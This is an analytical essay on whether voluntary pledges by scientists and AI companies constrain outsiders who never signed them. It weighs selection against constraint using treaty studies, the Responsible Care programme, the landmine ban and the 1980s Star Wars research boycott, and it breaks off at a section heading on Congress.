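# Do voluntary researcher pledges constrain those who never sign them?

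## What researchers have pledged and who did not sign

Scientists and technology companies sometimes publicly pledge not to do certain work, or to do it only under safeguards. In 1974, molecular biologists pledged to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. Biologists and chemists made pledges about biological and chemical weapons in the 1980s, AI researchers about weapons that attack targets without a human decision in 2018, and AI companies about their most capable models in 2023 and 2024. Each time, other people, companies or governments that had made no pledge could do the same work. The pledges did not legally bind them, so any effect on what they did had to be indirect.

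A *pledge* is a public promise, with no legal force, to refrain from some work or to do it only under stated safeguards. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that in 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, gave up a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into gut bacteria after a colleague warned of the danger. Her decision was not a pledge, because she made it privately. Many open letters are not pledges either, because they only ask others to act. Some of the AI researchers who signed a 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons had earlier signed letters urging the United Nations to consider rules on them, but DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) describes the pledge as the first text in which they promised not to develop such weapons themselves.

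A *signatory* is a person or organisation that has made the pledge, whether or not they literally signed it. An *outsider* is a person, company or state that can do the work in question but has not made the pledge. Someone with no laboratory and no training in biology is not an outsider to a pledge about gene splicing, because that person cannot do the work.

### Promises and the rules that resemble them

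A pledge covers only those who made it, and a signatory who breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the anger of colleagues. Professional codes, funding conditions, treaties and laws can have nearly the same wording but work quite differently.

A professional code describes how members of a profession should behave in general. *The biomedical engineer's pledge* is a code despite its title, because engineers who take it promise to put safety first, not to deceive patients and not to let their knowledge be used to violate human rights, but they don't promise to give up any particular experiment or product. A 2005 statement on biosecurity by the InterAcademy Panel, a network of national science academies, comes closer to a pledge because it told scientists to refuse research that has only harmful consequences. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential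 pandemic pathogens*, the academies of more than 60 countries endorsed it. But they did so on behalf of a profession, and each scientist has to judge which research, if any, fits the description.

Funders can enforce conditions by withholding money. An institution that takes support from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for recombinant DNA research must apply NIH's guidelines to all its research of that kind, including projects funded by others. If it does not comply, NIH can suspend or end the award, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. Researchers there must follow the guidelines whether or not they have pledged to. A company that takes no NIH money has no such duty. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed a broader biosafety policy to replace the guidelines.

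The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) compare the two in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, noting that individual scientists organised the meeting, while governments made the treaty. They count 188 states as parties to the treaty, four that have signed but not ratified it, and five that have done neither. For AI, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies the Council of Europe's 2024 convention as a treaty and the G7's code of conduct for AI developers as "soft law", meaning agreed principles that no court enforces.

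A law applies to everyone within its jurisdiction, including those who argued against it, but the line between laws and pledges can blur. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts rules by their formal legal status. It includes a voluntary code only if companies that adhere to it gain a formal presumption that they comply with a law already in force. That presumption gives signatories a benefit that a court would recognise. Commitments that companies make while they wait for a future law do not meet this test, so they remain pledges.

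### Four cases

The 1974 promise appeared in *Science* as a letter titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) said they would defer two types of experiment and asked scientists "throughout the world" to do the same. The first would give strains of bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They worried that the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, could carry new genes out of the laboratory because it also lives in the human gut. The *moratorium*, an agreed temporary stop, was to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the spread.

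Seven months later, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. They replaced most of the halt with safeguards. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) laid out four grades of containment and matched them to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. The grades ranged from laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench to airlocks and compulsory showers. A few experiments stayed off limits, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Individual scientists were to use the proposals as a guide until national bodies had written their own codes.

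Signatories of the biologists' pledge of the 1980s promised not to "knowingly" do research, or teach, in ways that helped anyone develop chemical or biological weapons. A scientist whose published results ended up in a weapon without her knowledge would not have broken it. The pledge had no end date and no safeguards that would make such work acceptable. Biologists and chemists circulated it with help from the Council for Responsible Genetics, a US non-profit. Its supporters feared that new military interest in biotechnology would undermine the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no verification system.

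In 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, organised a similar pledge for AI. Signatories of its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promise to take no part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support others who do. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. At the launch, Conn (2018) explained in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* that the term excluded drones then in use, which people controlled, and systems that only defend against other weapons.

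The AI companies' promises concern *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments, including to have testers inside and outside the company attack models before major releases, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to report what models can and cannot do. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

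In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of commitments. Each company would publish a *safety framework*, a document describing which severe risks the company will test for, what it will do if they appear, and the thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable. The strongest clause in AGORA's text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot bring a risk below its threshold.

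| Case | Date | What they promised | Who promised | Outsiders who mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Letter, July 1974; Asilomar meeting, February 1975 | To defer two types of experiment; later, to work under containment matched to the risk | 11 scientists signed the letter; the scientists at Asilomar backed the rules, though not unanimously | Molecular biologists elsewhere; companies hoping to sell products of the technique |
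| Biologists' pledge against weapons work | 1980s | Not to engage knowingly in research or teaching that furthers chemical or biological weapons | Individual biologists and chemists, more than 800 of them in the United States by October 1989 | Military research programmes, open or secret |
| Autonomous weapons pledge | July 2018 | To take no part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons | More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals at the launch | Armed forces and the firms that supply them |
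| Frontier AI commitments | White House, July 2023; Seoul, May 2024 | To test and secure models; to publish a safety framework; to hold back a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds | White House: 7 companies, later 16. Seoul: 16 companies, later 20 | AI developers that did not sign, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China |

### Four kinds of outsider

The non-signers closest to the signatories are colleagues in the same field, who read the same journals, apply to the same funders and referee one another's papers. The 1974 letter was meant mainly for them. Its signers knew that several groups were already planning experiments with the new technique, and they wanted those groups to wait.

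Commercial rivals can sell to customers a signatory might turn away. They don't have to care what the signatory's profession thinks of them, but they do need to keep their buyers, investors and staff. Sometimes only some of the competitors in a field have signed a pledge, as in frontier AI.

State programmes are government laboratories, armed forces and their contractors. They can work in secret, and their budgets do not depend on customers or grant panels. Some pledges deliberately exclude them. Yi notes that the biologist David Baltimore opened the Asilomar meeting by telling participants that military uses of gene splicing were not up for discussion. A state can also support a pledge's aim without being bound by it. The Future of Life Institute lists 30 countries, including China but not the United States or Russia, that had endorsed the call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Endorsing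 the call was a diplomatic position and did not commit any of them to stop its own work.

People and organizations that enter the field later had no chance to sign at the start. They may be students, new companies, or established laboratories that take up a technique once it becomes easy. In 1975, Berg and colleagues recommended training courses because they expected laboratories with little experience of such work to take it up.

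These kinds of non-signers overlap. Genentech, which grew out of Herbert Boyer's efforts to commercialise gene splicing, was a commercial outsider and also a latecomer, since it was founded in 1976. Boyer had signed the 1974 letter for himself, but the company had made no promise.

Who counts as an outsider also depends on the pledge. Apple joined the White House commitments in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), but it is not a Seoul signatory. The Chinese developer Zhipu was one of the original Seoul signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but it never joined the White House commitments. Outsiders can also sign later. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, signed the White House commitments in September 2023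 but joined the Seoul commitments only in February 2025, together with Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, as MLex (2025) reported.

### Promises by people and promises by companies

Individual scientists signed the 1974 pledge and the 1980s pledge. Both individuals and organisations signed the 2018 pledge. Only companies, not individual researchers, signed the frontier AI commitments.

Who can break a pledge depends on whether an individual or a company made it. A researcher's own pledge goes with her from job to job, and only she can break it. An employer who wants the work done has to persuade her or find another person. When a company makes the pledge, its executives can keep it, reinterpret it or drop it for the whole staff in one decision. An employee who wanted to keep it can object or resign, but if she moves to a firm that never signed, no pledge covers her work unless she has made her own.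 A new chief executive or owner inherits a commitment that somebody else made. A team can also break the company's pledge by skipping a promised test, without any decision by executives.

A company can also change what its promise requires without openly breaking it. Under the Seoul text, signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future" if the companies explain the changes publicly. The companies set their own thresholds, although outside bodies such as their home governments should have a say. If one company abandons the Seoul commitments, the list of 20 loses an entire developer, with all its staff and computing power, whereas one scientist who abandoned the 1974 moratorium would have returned one laboratory to the deferred experiments.

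### Routes from a pledge to an outsider

There are seven ways a pledge might change what a non-signer does, but showing that it did requires asking what the non-signer would have done without it.

- *Labour*: if enough skilled people refuse a kind of work, a programme that wants it done may have trouble hiring.
- *Sales*: a company that refuses to supply a product or service may leave a buyer without it, unless another seller steps in.
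- *Publication*: signatories can keep back results that outsiders would need, as a handful of physicists hoped to do in 1939 when, according to Time's *Doomsday*, they asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.
- *Money*: a funder can turn the promise into a condition of its grants, so that researchers who never made it must follow it or go without.
- *Stigma*: a well-known refusal can make the work look shameful, and outsiders may then avoid it to protect their own reputations.
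- *Competition*: rivals may copy the signatories' safeguards to win customers and recruits, or they may treat the signatories' restraint as a chance to get ahead.
- *Law*: legislators or treaty negotiators can take the promise as a model and make it compulsory for everyone in their reach.

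## What it means for a pledge to constrain an outsider

A pledge constrains an outsider when the outsider acts differently than it would have if nobody had made the pledge. It might drop the work, delay it, do less of it or add a safeguard. A laboratory that never wanted to do an experiment is not constrained when others pledge not to do it.

Suppose ten laboratories outside a pledge could do a certain experiment, and eight of them abstain after the pledge. If seven would have abstained anyway, because they lacked the money or the interest or already thought the experiment dangerous, the pledge changed the conduct of only one of the ten. Janet Mertz was like those seven, because she gave up her tumour-virus experiment three years before the 1974 letter.

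By the same numbers, three laboratories would have done the experiment without the pledge, and the pledge stopped one of the three. That fraction matters more if each experiment carries its own small risk, since the other seven laboratories were never going to add to the danger. If a single experiment is enough to cause the harm or make the discovery, the pledge achieved little, because two laboratories still went ahead.

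A net effect of one can also result from opposing changes. The pledge might have persuaded two laboratories to stop, while a third, which would have abstained, started because the signatories had left the work to others. Eight laboratories still abstain, but there is also replacement, because one is now doing the work that signatories refused.

What a laboratory would have done without the pledge also depends on whether it would have learned of the hazard elsewhere. The 1974 letter both announced a halt and described a hazard. If researchers stopped because the letter convinced them that the experiment was dangerous, it changed their conduct, even if they cared nothing for the signers' opinion. But if they would have heard the same warning at a conference a month later, the letter only made them stop sooner.

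Nobody can observe what outsiders would have done without the pledge. Researchers have to estimate it from other evidence, such as what outsiders did before the pledge or what similar outsiders did where there was no pledge. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about how to make such estimates for treaties, and much of that argument also applies to pledges.

### Do promises constrain, or only sort?

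By the mid-1990s several scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties, although hardly anyone punishes the states that don't. They concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepted the finding but not the conclusion. Their argument runs as follows:

1. States choose which treaties to make, and on what terms.
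2. They rarely put much effort into negotiating terms that they expect to keep breaking.
3. Most treaties therefore require only a modest change from what the members would have done anyway.
4. When the required change is small, a member gains little by cheating, so few members cheat even if nobody would punish them.
5. A high rate of compliance therefore does not show that a treaty changed much, or that states would keep a more demanding one without penalties.

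They compare this to the case of a school board member whose district has cut its orchestra's rehearsals. She attends 15 concerts there and 15 in a rival district that made no cuts, and hears about equally few mistakes in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her own district's orchestra may have switched to easier music. To judge the cuts, she would need to know how hard the pieces were. Downs and colleagues call the treaty equivalent of difficulty the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

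The argument depends mostly on its third step, and the evidence for that step comes largely from arms control and the environment. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union cut the number of launchers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Several agreements at the end of the Cold War are exceptions, because they made deep cuts in weapons without providing for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet collapse had changed what Moscow would have done without an agreement. That may well be right, but it depends on an estimate that nobody can check, and critics could make the opposite estimate. Downs and colleagues also concede that showing the compliance figures to be misleading does not prove that enforcement matters.

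Pledges have no formal penalties, so people will probably pledge mostly to give up what they can easily spare. Outsiders who abstain from the work may have had no use for it, while those who refuse to sign may value it most. This creates a *selection effect*, in which a pledge appears to influence signers and abstaining outsiders who would have behaved the same way without it.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to measure the selection effect in one treaty. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise not to restrict the currency people need for ordinary foreign payments, such as those for imports. Her data covered up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Signatories imposed restrictions in 26% of yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. Beth Simmons had earlier estimated that signing made a country up to 27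 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, after controlling for measurable differences between the two groups, such as economic growth.

Von Stein found that much of the change came too early for signing to have caused it in any simple way. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before they signed. The Fund usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions, so signing partly reflected changes that countries had already made. She then built a statistical model to account for unmeasured influences, such as a government's commitment to liberal economics. In that model, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing from the second year on. She attributed between 31% and 95% of the earlier estimate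 to selection.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both sort governments and constrain them. A government that signs in good faith may later face a crisis it did not foresee, and its promise then gives it a reason to keep complying. They add that governments may start complying early because they intend to sign, in which case the treaty partly caused the change before signature. Von Stein had considered this and thought it unlikely. Countries were more likely to restrict payments after the year of signing than during it, which is odd if they were trying to build a reputation. Future signatories had also behaved better than countries that never signed, even long before signature.

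The rest of the dispute is about method. Simmons and Hopkins kept von Stein's other modelling choices fixed and found that correcting for selection reduced the effect only from 13.7 to 9.8 points for countries that had just had restrictions. Most of the gap between the two studies came from other choices, especially how each handled the passage of time. They then matched 42 to 47 signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data, with non-signatories that had similar records and economies. A year after signing, the signatories were 24.2 points less likely to impose restrictions, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1. That interval is very wide, and matching corrects only for measured differences.

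A later reanalysis found some evidence for each side. In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) allowed for unmeasured influences while making weaker assumptions about their statistical form. They estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 5.9 percentage points among the countries that signed, and that the effect lasted about a decade. Signing would have reduced the chance by 10.5 points among the countries that did not sign, which fits the selection argument's prediction that those countries would have had to change more. The raw gap between members and non-members is 50 points, of which the promise itself may account for about six.

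All these studies measure how signing a treaty affects signatories by comparing them with non-signatories. They therefore assume that the treaty did not affect non-signatories, but whether a pledge affects outsiders is the question here.

### Responsible Care and the companies outside it

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a closer parallel to a pledge. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public lost trust in the whole industry. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, created the programme and required all its members to adopt it. Members accepted ten principles and six codes covering matters such as pollution and worker safety. The codes specified management practices but set no limits on emissions. Each company assessed its own progress, and when King and Lenox examined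 the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

The study used the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. It covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol, and compared each facility with others of its size in the same branch of the industry. In 1990, 130 of the firms belonged to the programme.

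Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began. This selection was the opposite of that in the IMF case, probably because the association did not vet its members' performance and companies with poor records had the most to gain from a better image. Members then cleaned up no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simpler of King and Lenox's two statistical models, but the difference was not significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms.

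After 1990, the annual rate of reduction in toxic emissions was about 11 percentage points higher than before among non-members, and about two points higher among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members improve more than it helped members, perhaps because customers and campaigners turned their attention to companies without the label.

If that is right, Responsible Care constrained outsiders but had little effect on its own signatories. The evidence is weak, though. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and that or anything else that pushed the industry to clean up after that year would produce the same pattern. Members may also have responded differently to the same outside pressure, because they were often larger and started with higher emissions. Comparing the industry with a similar one that had no such programme would help separate these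 explanations, but the study compares chemical companies only with one another.

Later work confirms the disappointing result for members. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used the characteristics of a firm's other plants to correct for firms choosing whether to join. Strict rules on a plant in New Jersey, for instance, might make it cheaper for the company to join the programme, but would not directly change pollution at its plant in Louisiana. Plants in the programme did not reduce their pollution, relative to their size, any more than equivalent plants outside it. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7–9%.

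This is good evidence that joining brought no advantage in pollution control, but weaker evidence that the programme had no effect on the industry. If it had led members and non-members to improve by the same amount, there would also be no gap between them. Likewise, when signatories and outsiders behave the same, a pledge may have had no effect or may have affected both groups equally.

### How a norm might reach those who hold out

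A *norm* is a shared expectation about proper conduct that people follow partly because others expect it. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe three stages by which norms spread among states. First, committed advocates try to persuade governments that a practice they have long accepted is wrong. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and others adopt it more quickly, because they want to conform, to look legitimate or to think well of themselves. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it, as most people now do with women's right to vote.

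Their account of women's suffrage shows how one might tell such a process from mere agreement. American campaigners met at Seneca Falls in 1848, but only 20 countries had adopted women's suffrage by 1930. About 48 more did so in the next 20 years. Until 1930, every country that gave women the vote did so under strong pressure from its own suffrage movement, whereas some later adopters faced no such pressure. This change is better evidence of outside influence than the faster pace alone, which could also occur if many countries had similar reasons to adopt suffrage at about the same time.

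The theory predicts that holdouts will face little pressure at first and much more after the tipping point, which many norms never reach. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm rarely tips before about a third of states have adopted it, and that some states' support matters more than others'. A weapons ban, for example, needs support from countries that make or use the weapon. But they concede that nobody has explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. Their estimate also comes from states, and there is no reason to expect the same fraction among laboratories or companies.

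Under the theory, a holdout can recognise a norm without obeying it. A government that feels it must explain its conduct shows that it knows what others expect, but it may continue anyway. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore look for norms in governments' justifications and treat changes in behaviour as a separate question.

### The landmine ban and the United States

The usual example of a norm that influenced states outside an agreement is the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often cite. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 legally binds the states that joined it, so it is stronger than a pledge, but it has no legal force over states that stayed out. By May 1997, 60 governments, about a third of the world's total, supported a ban. France and Britain, which both produced mines, began to support one in the middle of the year, and more than 120 states signed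 the treaty in December.

The United States did not sign the treaty banning landmines. It wanted an exception for South Korea, where it relied on mines to slow any invasion from the North. Finnemore and Sikkink treat its explanations about Korea as a sign that it recognised the new norm, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the norm changed what the United States did.

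The United States changed some of its conduct. Congress halted exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, and the country stopped producing them in 1997. American forces did not lay them on any large scale in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1998 President Clinton set 2006 as a target for joining the treaty if the military could find alternatives. But the United States kept a stockpile of millions of mines and the option of using them in Korea, and it never joined.

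The treaty can't have caused the export ban, which came five years earlier. The campaign to ban mines was already under way and may have influenced Congress. The United States also gave up fairly little by making these changes. American forces had other weapons, including mines that destroy themselves after a set time, and they spent much of the period fighting insurgents, against whom minefields were of little use. In Korea, where commanders thought mines most useful, the government kept them.

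Later presidents repeatedly reversed US policy. In 2004 George W. Bush dropped the aim of joining the treaty, though he promised to stop using mines that do not destroy themselves. Barack Obama limited use to Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. In 2024 Biden agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which had joined the treaty. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth revoked Biden's limits in December 2025. The treaty's membership hardly changed between 2014 and 2022, so the number of states backing the norm cannot explain these swings. The president's party predicts them much better. Stigma may have made restraint more attractive to presidents who already leaned towards it, but restraint had not become habitual enough to survive a change of government.

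The norm has since weakened among members too. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines widely in Ukraine. Their governments said they needed every available means of defence. In this case, an outsider's conduct led members to abandon their promise.

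The ban probably did constrain the United States somewhat, mainly in the mines it made and sold and in how openly it could plan to use them. The strongest evidence is that some administrations repeatedly tried to come close to the treaty's terms without joining it. But the ban had the most effect where restraint required little sacrifice and the least where the military saw a real need for mines, and later governments could undo much of that restraint.

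### Five checks

The cases in later sections rarely include matched comparisons or thousands of factory reports. Most of the evidence is a sequence of events and some statements about motives. Five checks can help separate constraint from selection, though an outsider may pass a check for reasons unrelated to the pledge.

Timing is the first thing to check because it can quickly rule out a claim. If an outsider gave up the work before anyone proposed a pledge, the pledge did not cause it, though a change shortly beforehand needs a closer look because the outsider may have expected a pledge and the criticism that would follow. If the outsider stopped afterwards, it still matters whether it had already been cutting back, as the future Article VIII signatories had.

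The outsider's stated reasons are also evidence of whether the pledge constrained it. A memo in which managers discuss losing staff or customers over the pledge is better evidence than a press release, especially if they wrote it before the decision and did not expect others to read it. A public statement praising the pledge is easy to make, so it is weak evidence. A public excuse for ignoring the pledge suggests that the outsider felt some pressure, but also that the pressure failed.

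Abstaining is also stronger evidence of constraint when it is expensive. A company that turns down a profitable contract has given up something it would probably have taken otherwise, unlike one that renounces a product it had no plans to sell. An outsider may still turn down the contract because of its own moral objections, but selection explains restraint much more easily when the outsider loses little money by it.

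If a pledge works through pressure, more pressure should usually produce more change. Companies with well-known brands should respond more than those that sell only to a few industrial buyers, and conduct should slip when public attention fades. Comparing outsiders by how much pressure they face fails if campaigners concentrate on those most likely to give in. The comparison can also miss a threshold below which added pressure may have no visible effect.

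The strictest test of whether a pledge constrains an outsider is how the outsider behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. If it abstains in public but continues the work in secret, the pledge may have changed where the work happens and who knows about it without reducing how much is done. If it also abstains in secret, concern for its reputation is unlikely to be the main reason. It may have come to share the norm, or it may never have wanted to do the work. Evidence of secret conduct often depends on inspections, defectors or archives that open decades later, so it is usually missing for recent pledges.

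## How refusing to work affects a programme's supply of researchers

A pledge might constrain a weapons programme, or a company building a risky AI model, by leaving it short of people who can do the work. That argument has three premises:

1. Few people have the skills that the project needs.
2. Enough of those who sign the pledge would otherwise have joined the project.
3. The project cannot replace them by training newcomers or by paying more to people who did not sign.

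Suppose 1,000 people have the skills for a weapons programme that needs 100 researchers, and 200 of them would be willing to join. Then 600 of the 1,000 pledge to refuse. If willing people are as likely to sign as everyone else, 120 of the 200 sign, and the remaining 80 are 20 too few. But if the same 600 signatures all come from the 800 who would never have joined, the programme still has 200 people to choose from, as it did before the pledge.

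Much less selection than that would remove the shortage. If half of the willing people and five-eighths of the unwilling sign, the pledge again collects 600 signatures, but 100 willing people are left and the programme can fill every post.

Even when signing is random, the programme may find its missing 20 people. Of those who have not signed, 320 did not want to join, and a pay rise that won over one in sixteen of them would supply the 20. A government with a few years to spare can also train new people, as the Soviet Union did for its biological weapons programme. However, the example treats all qualified people as equally useful. If the best people have refused, a programme that fills all its posts may still work more slowly or make more mistakes.

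### The boycott of Star Wars research

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to devise a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars, studied lasers, interceptor missiles and other ways to shoot down Soviet warheads. In 1984 its managers opened an Innovative Science and Technology office to bring in universities and small businesses, and in spring 1985 the office began recruiting academics. It soon received some 3,000 inquiries from scientists. The office called the response "immediate and overwhelming" in a briefing document, according to Science for the People's *Science and the Military*, a 1988 magazine issue sympathetic to the boycott.

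In June 1985, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began circulating a petition against SDI money, *Physics Today* reported. The physicists John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois, and the organisers later merged the two. Thomsen (2018), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, reprints the joint text. Its signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that no defence could be reliable enough to protect the American population, and that a partial one would speed up the arms race. They expected SDI money to blur the line between open and classified research. They also warned that anyone who took part would lend their institution's name to the programme while it sought support in Congress.

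By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. By October the total was nearly 7,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'*. The signatories included 57% of the faculty in the 20 highest-rated physics departments in the United States. If each signature had meant one fewer researcher for SDI, the programme would have lost more than half of the faculty in those departments.

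But SDI did not depend much on academic physicists. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, broke down the programme's contract money for the 1985 fiscal year in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986). Of the money that auditors could classify, businesses received 83.4%, the Energy Department's national laboratories 6.6%, and educational institutions 1.9%. The records were incomplete, and because they cover a year that ended before most signatories had signed, they show what the programme needed at the start, not how it adapted to the boycott. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to SDI's director, said in 1986 that very little SDI research was basic research and that he believed only a small percentage of engineers had signed.

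Staff at companies and national laboratories would have found the pledge much harder to keep. They rarely controlled where their funding came from, so for some of them refusing SDI money would have meant resigning. Critics in those laboratories instead wrote a letter to Congress, signed by more than 2,000 current and former staff, which asked for limits on the programme but did not commit anyone to refuse work. Resignations seem to have been rare. Ruquist, in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars and a Good Job*, describes leaving a major SDI contractor in February 1987 so that he could criticise the programme. He thought he might be the first person to leave the defence establishment for that reason.

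### Would the signatories have taken the money?

Some of the researchers who signed would probably have applied for the programme's money otherwise. *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (The Press, 1985) quoted organisers at Princeton who expected refusal to hurt signatories, because other funding was getting scarce. But about two-fifths of the signatories were graduate students, who seldom apply for grants in their own name.

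Opinion polls cannot settle the matter either. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group opposed to SDI, hired a polling firm that interviewed 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory. They thought, by 54% to 29%, that SDI was a step in the wrong direction, but 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it. So a physicist could oppose the programme and still see nothing wrong with taking its money for an experiment. Others may have approved of the research without wanting to do it themselves.

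The pattern by field fits the selection argument better. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physicists had signed by the end of September 1985, but the petition had made less progress among engineers there. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts, according to Physics Today. Most of the likely participants worked on microwaves, electronic devices or particle beams, all useful to a programme to destroy missiles in flight. Most of a physics department could refuse SDI work without removing many of these people from the programme's supply of researchers.

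Nobody seems to have compared the names of the 3,000 inquirers with those of the signatories. That comparison would show how many signatories had considered SDI money before refusing it, although an inquiry took little effort and many inquirers might never have applied.

### Did SDI run short?

In October 1987 a spokesman for the programme said the boycott had had "absolutely no impact". He had an obvious reason to say so, but the funding figures mostly support him. Robert Krinsky, writing in Science for the People, put SDI's funding of academic institutions at $24 million in 1985, $133.4 million in 1986 and $101.3 million in 1987, in 1982 dollars. His 1985 figure may be too high, because GAO gives the same sum for the science office's entire research programme that year and found only $18.6 million in contracts with educational institutions. Either way, universities received several times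 as much SDI money while the pledge was spreading as they had in 1985.

The fall of about a quarter in 1987 came while SDI's total budget was still growing, which could mean that the office was finding fewer academics willing to work for it. But the programme had two years to commit the money Congress gave it, so the fall could also reflect when officials signed contracts.

The Pentagon was also paying to train new researchers. In 1986 Congress gave it $90 million for a University Research Initiative, partly to increase the number of science and engineering students in fields of military interest. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, argued in the same magazine that military funding gradually makes researchers willing to do military work. He wrote that hardly anyone sets out to make biological weapons, but students and young faculty who begin with harmless projects on military grants may come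 to depend on that money and move on to other work it funds. If he was right, refusing grants early in a career could reduce the later supply of willing researchers, an effect that two years of contract figures would not show.

For some researchers, SDI was a sponsor like any other. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes a Cornell electrical engineer who used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals.

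The boycott may have lowered the quality of the researchers SDI could recruit. James Ionson, who ran the science office, said he was ordered to attract the most brilliant minds in the country. After many of them refused, he remarked that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". That is doubtful for the new ideas his office existed to find, though it may be true of routine measurements. SDI's director, General James Abrahamson, said in 1986 that the campaign was "having a lot of impact" and that he would have liked many of the signatories on his side. But he was talking about support, and did not mention any project that had failed for lack of staff.

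Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, seemed unworried about finding researchers. At his confirmation hearing in July 1985, he told senators that he did not want to fund outspoken opponents of the department's aims, even for basic research. An official who feared a shortage would have had good reason to keep funding them.

The campaign constrained some people who never signed. As it spread among Cornell's faculty and administrators, the university decided that anyone applying for SDI money must tell the sponsor in writing that Cornell did not allow classified research. It also barred sponsors from using Cornell's name in publicity. These rules applied to engineers who wanted SDI contracts as well as to colleagues who opposed such contracts. They changed the terms of SDI work but did not stop anyone from doing it.

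### The effect on Congress

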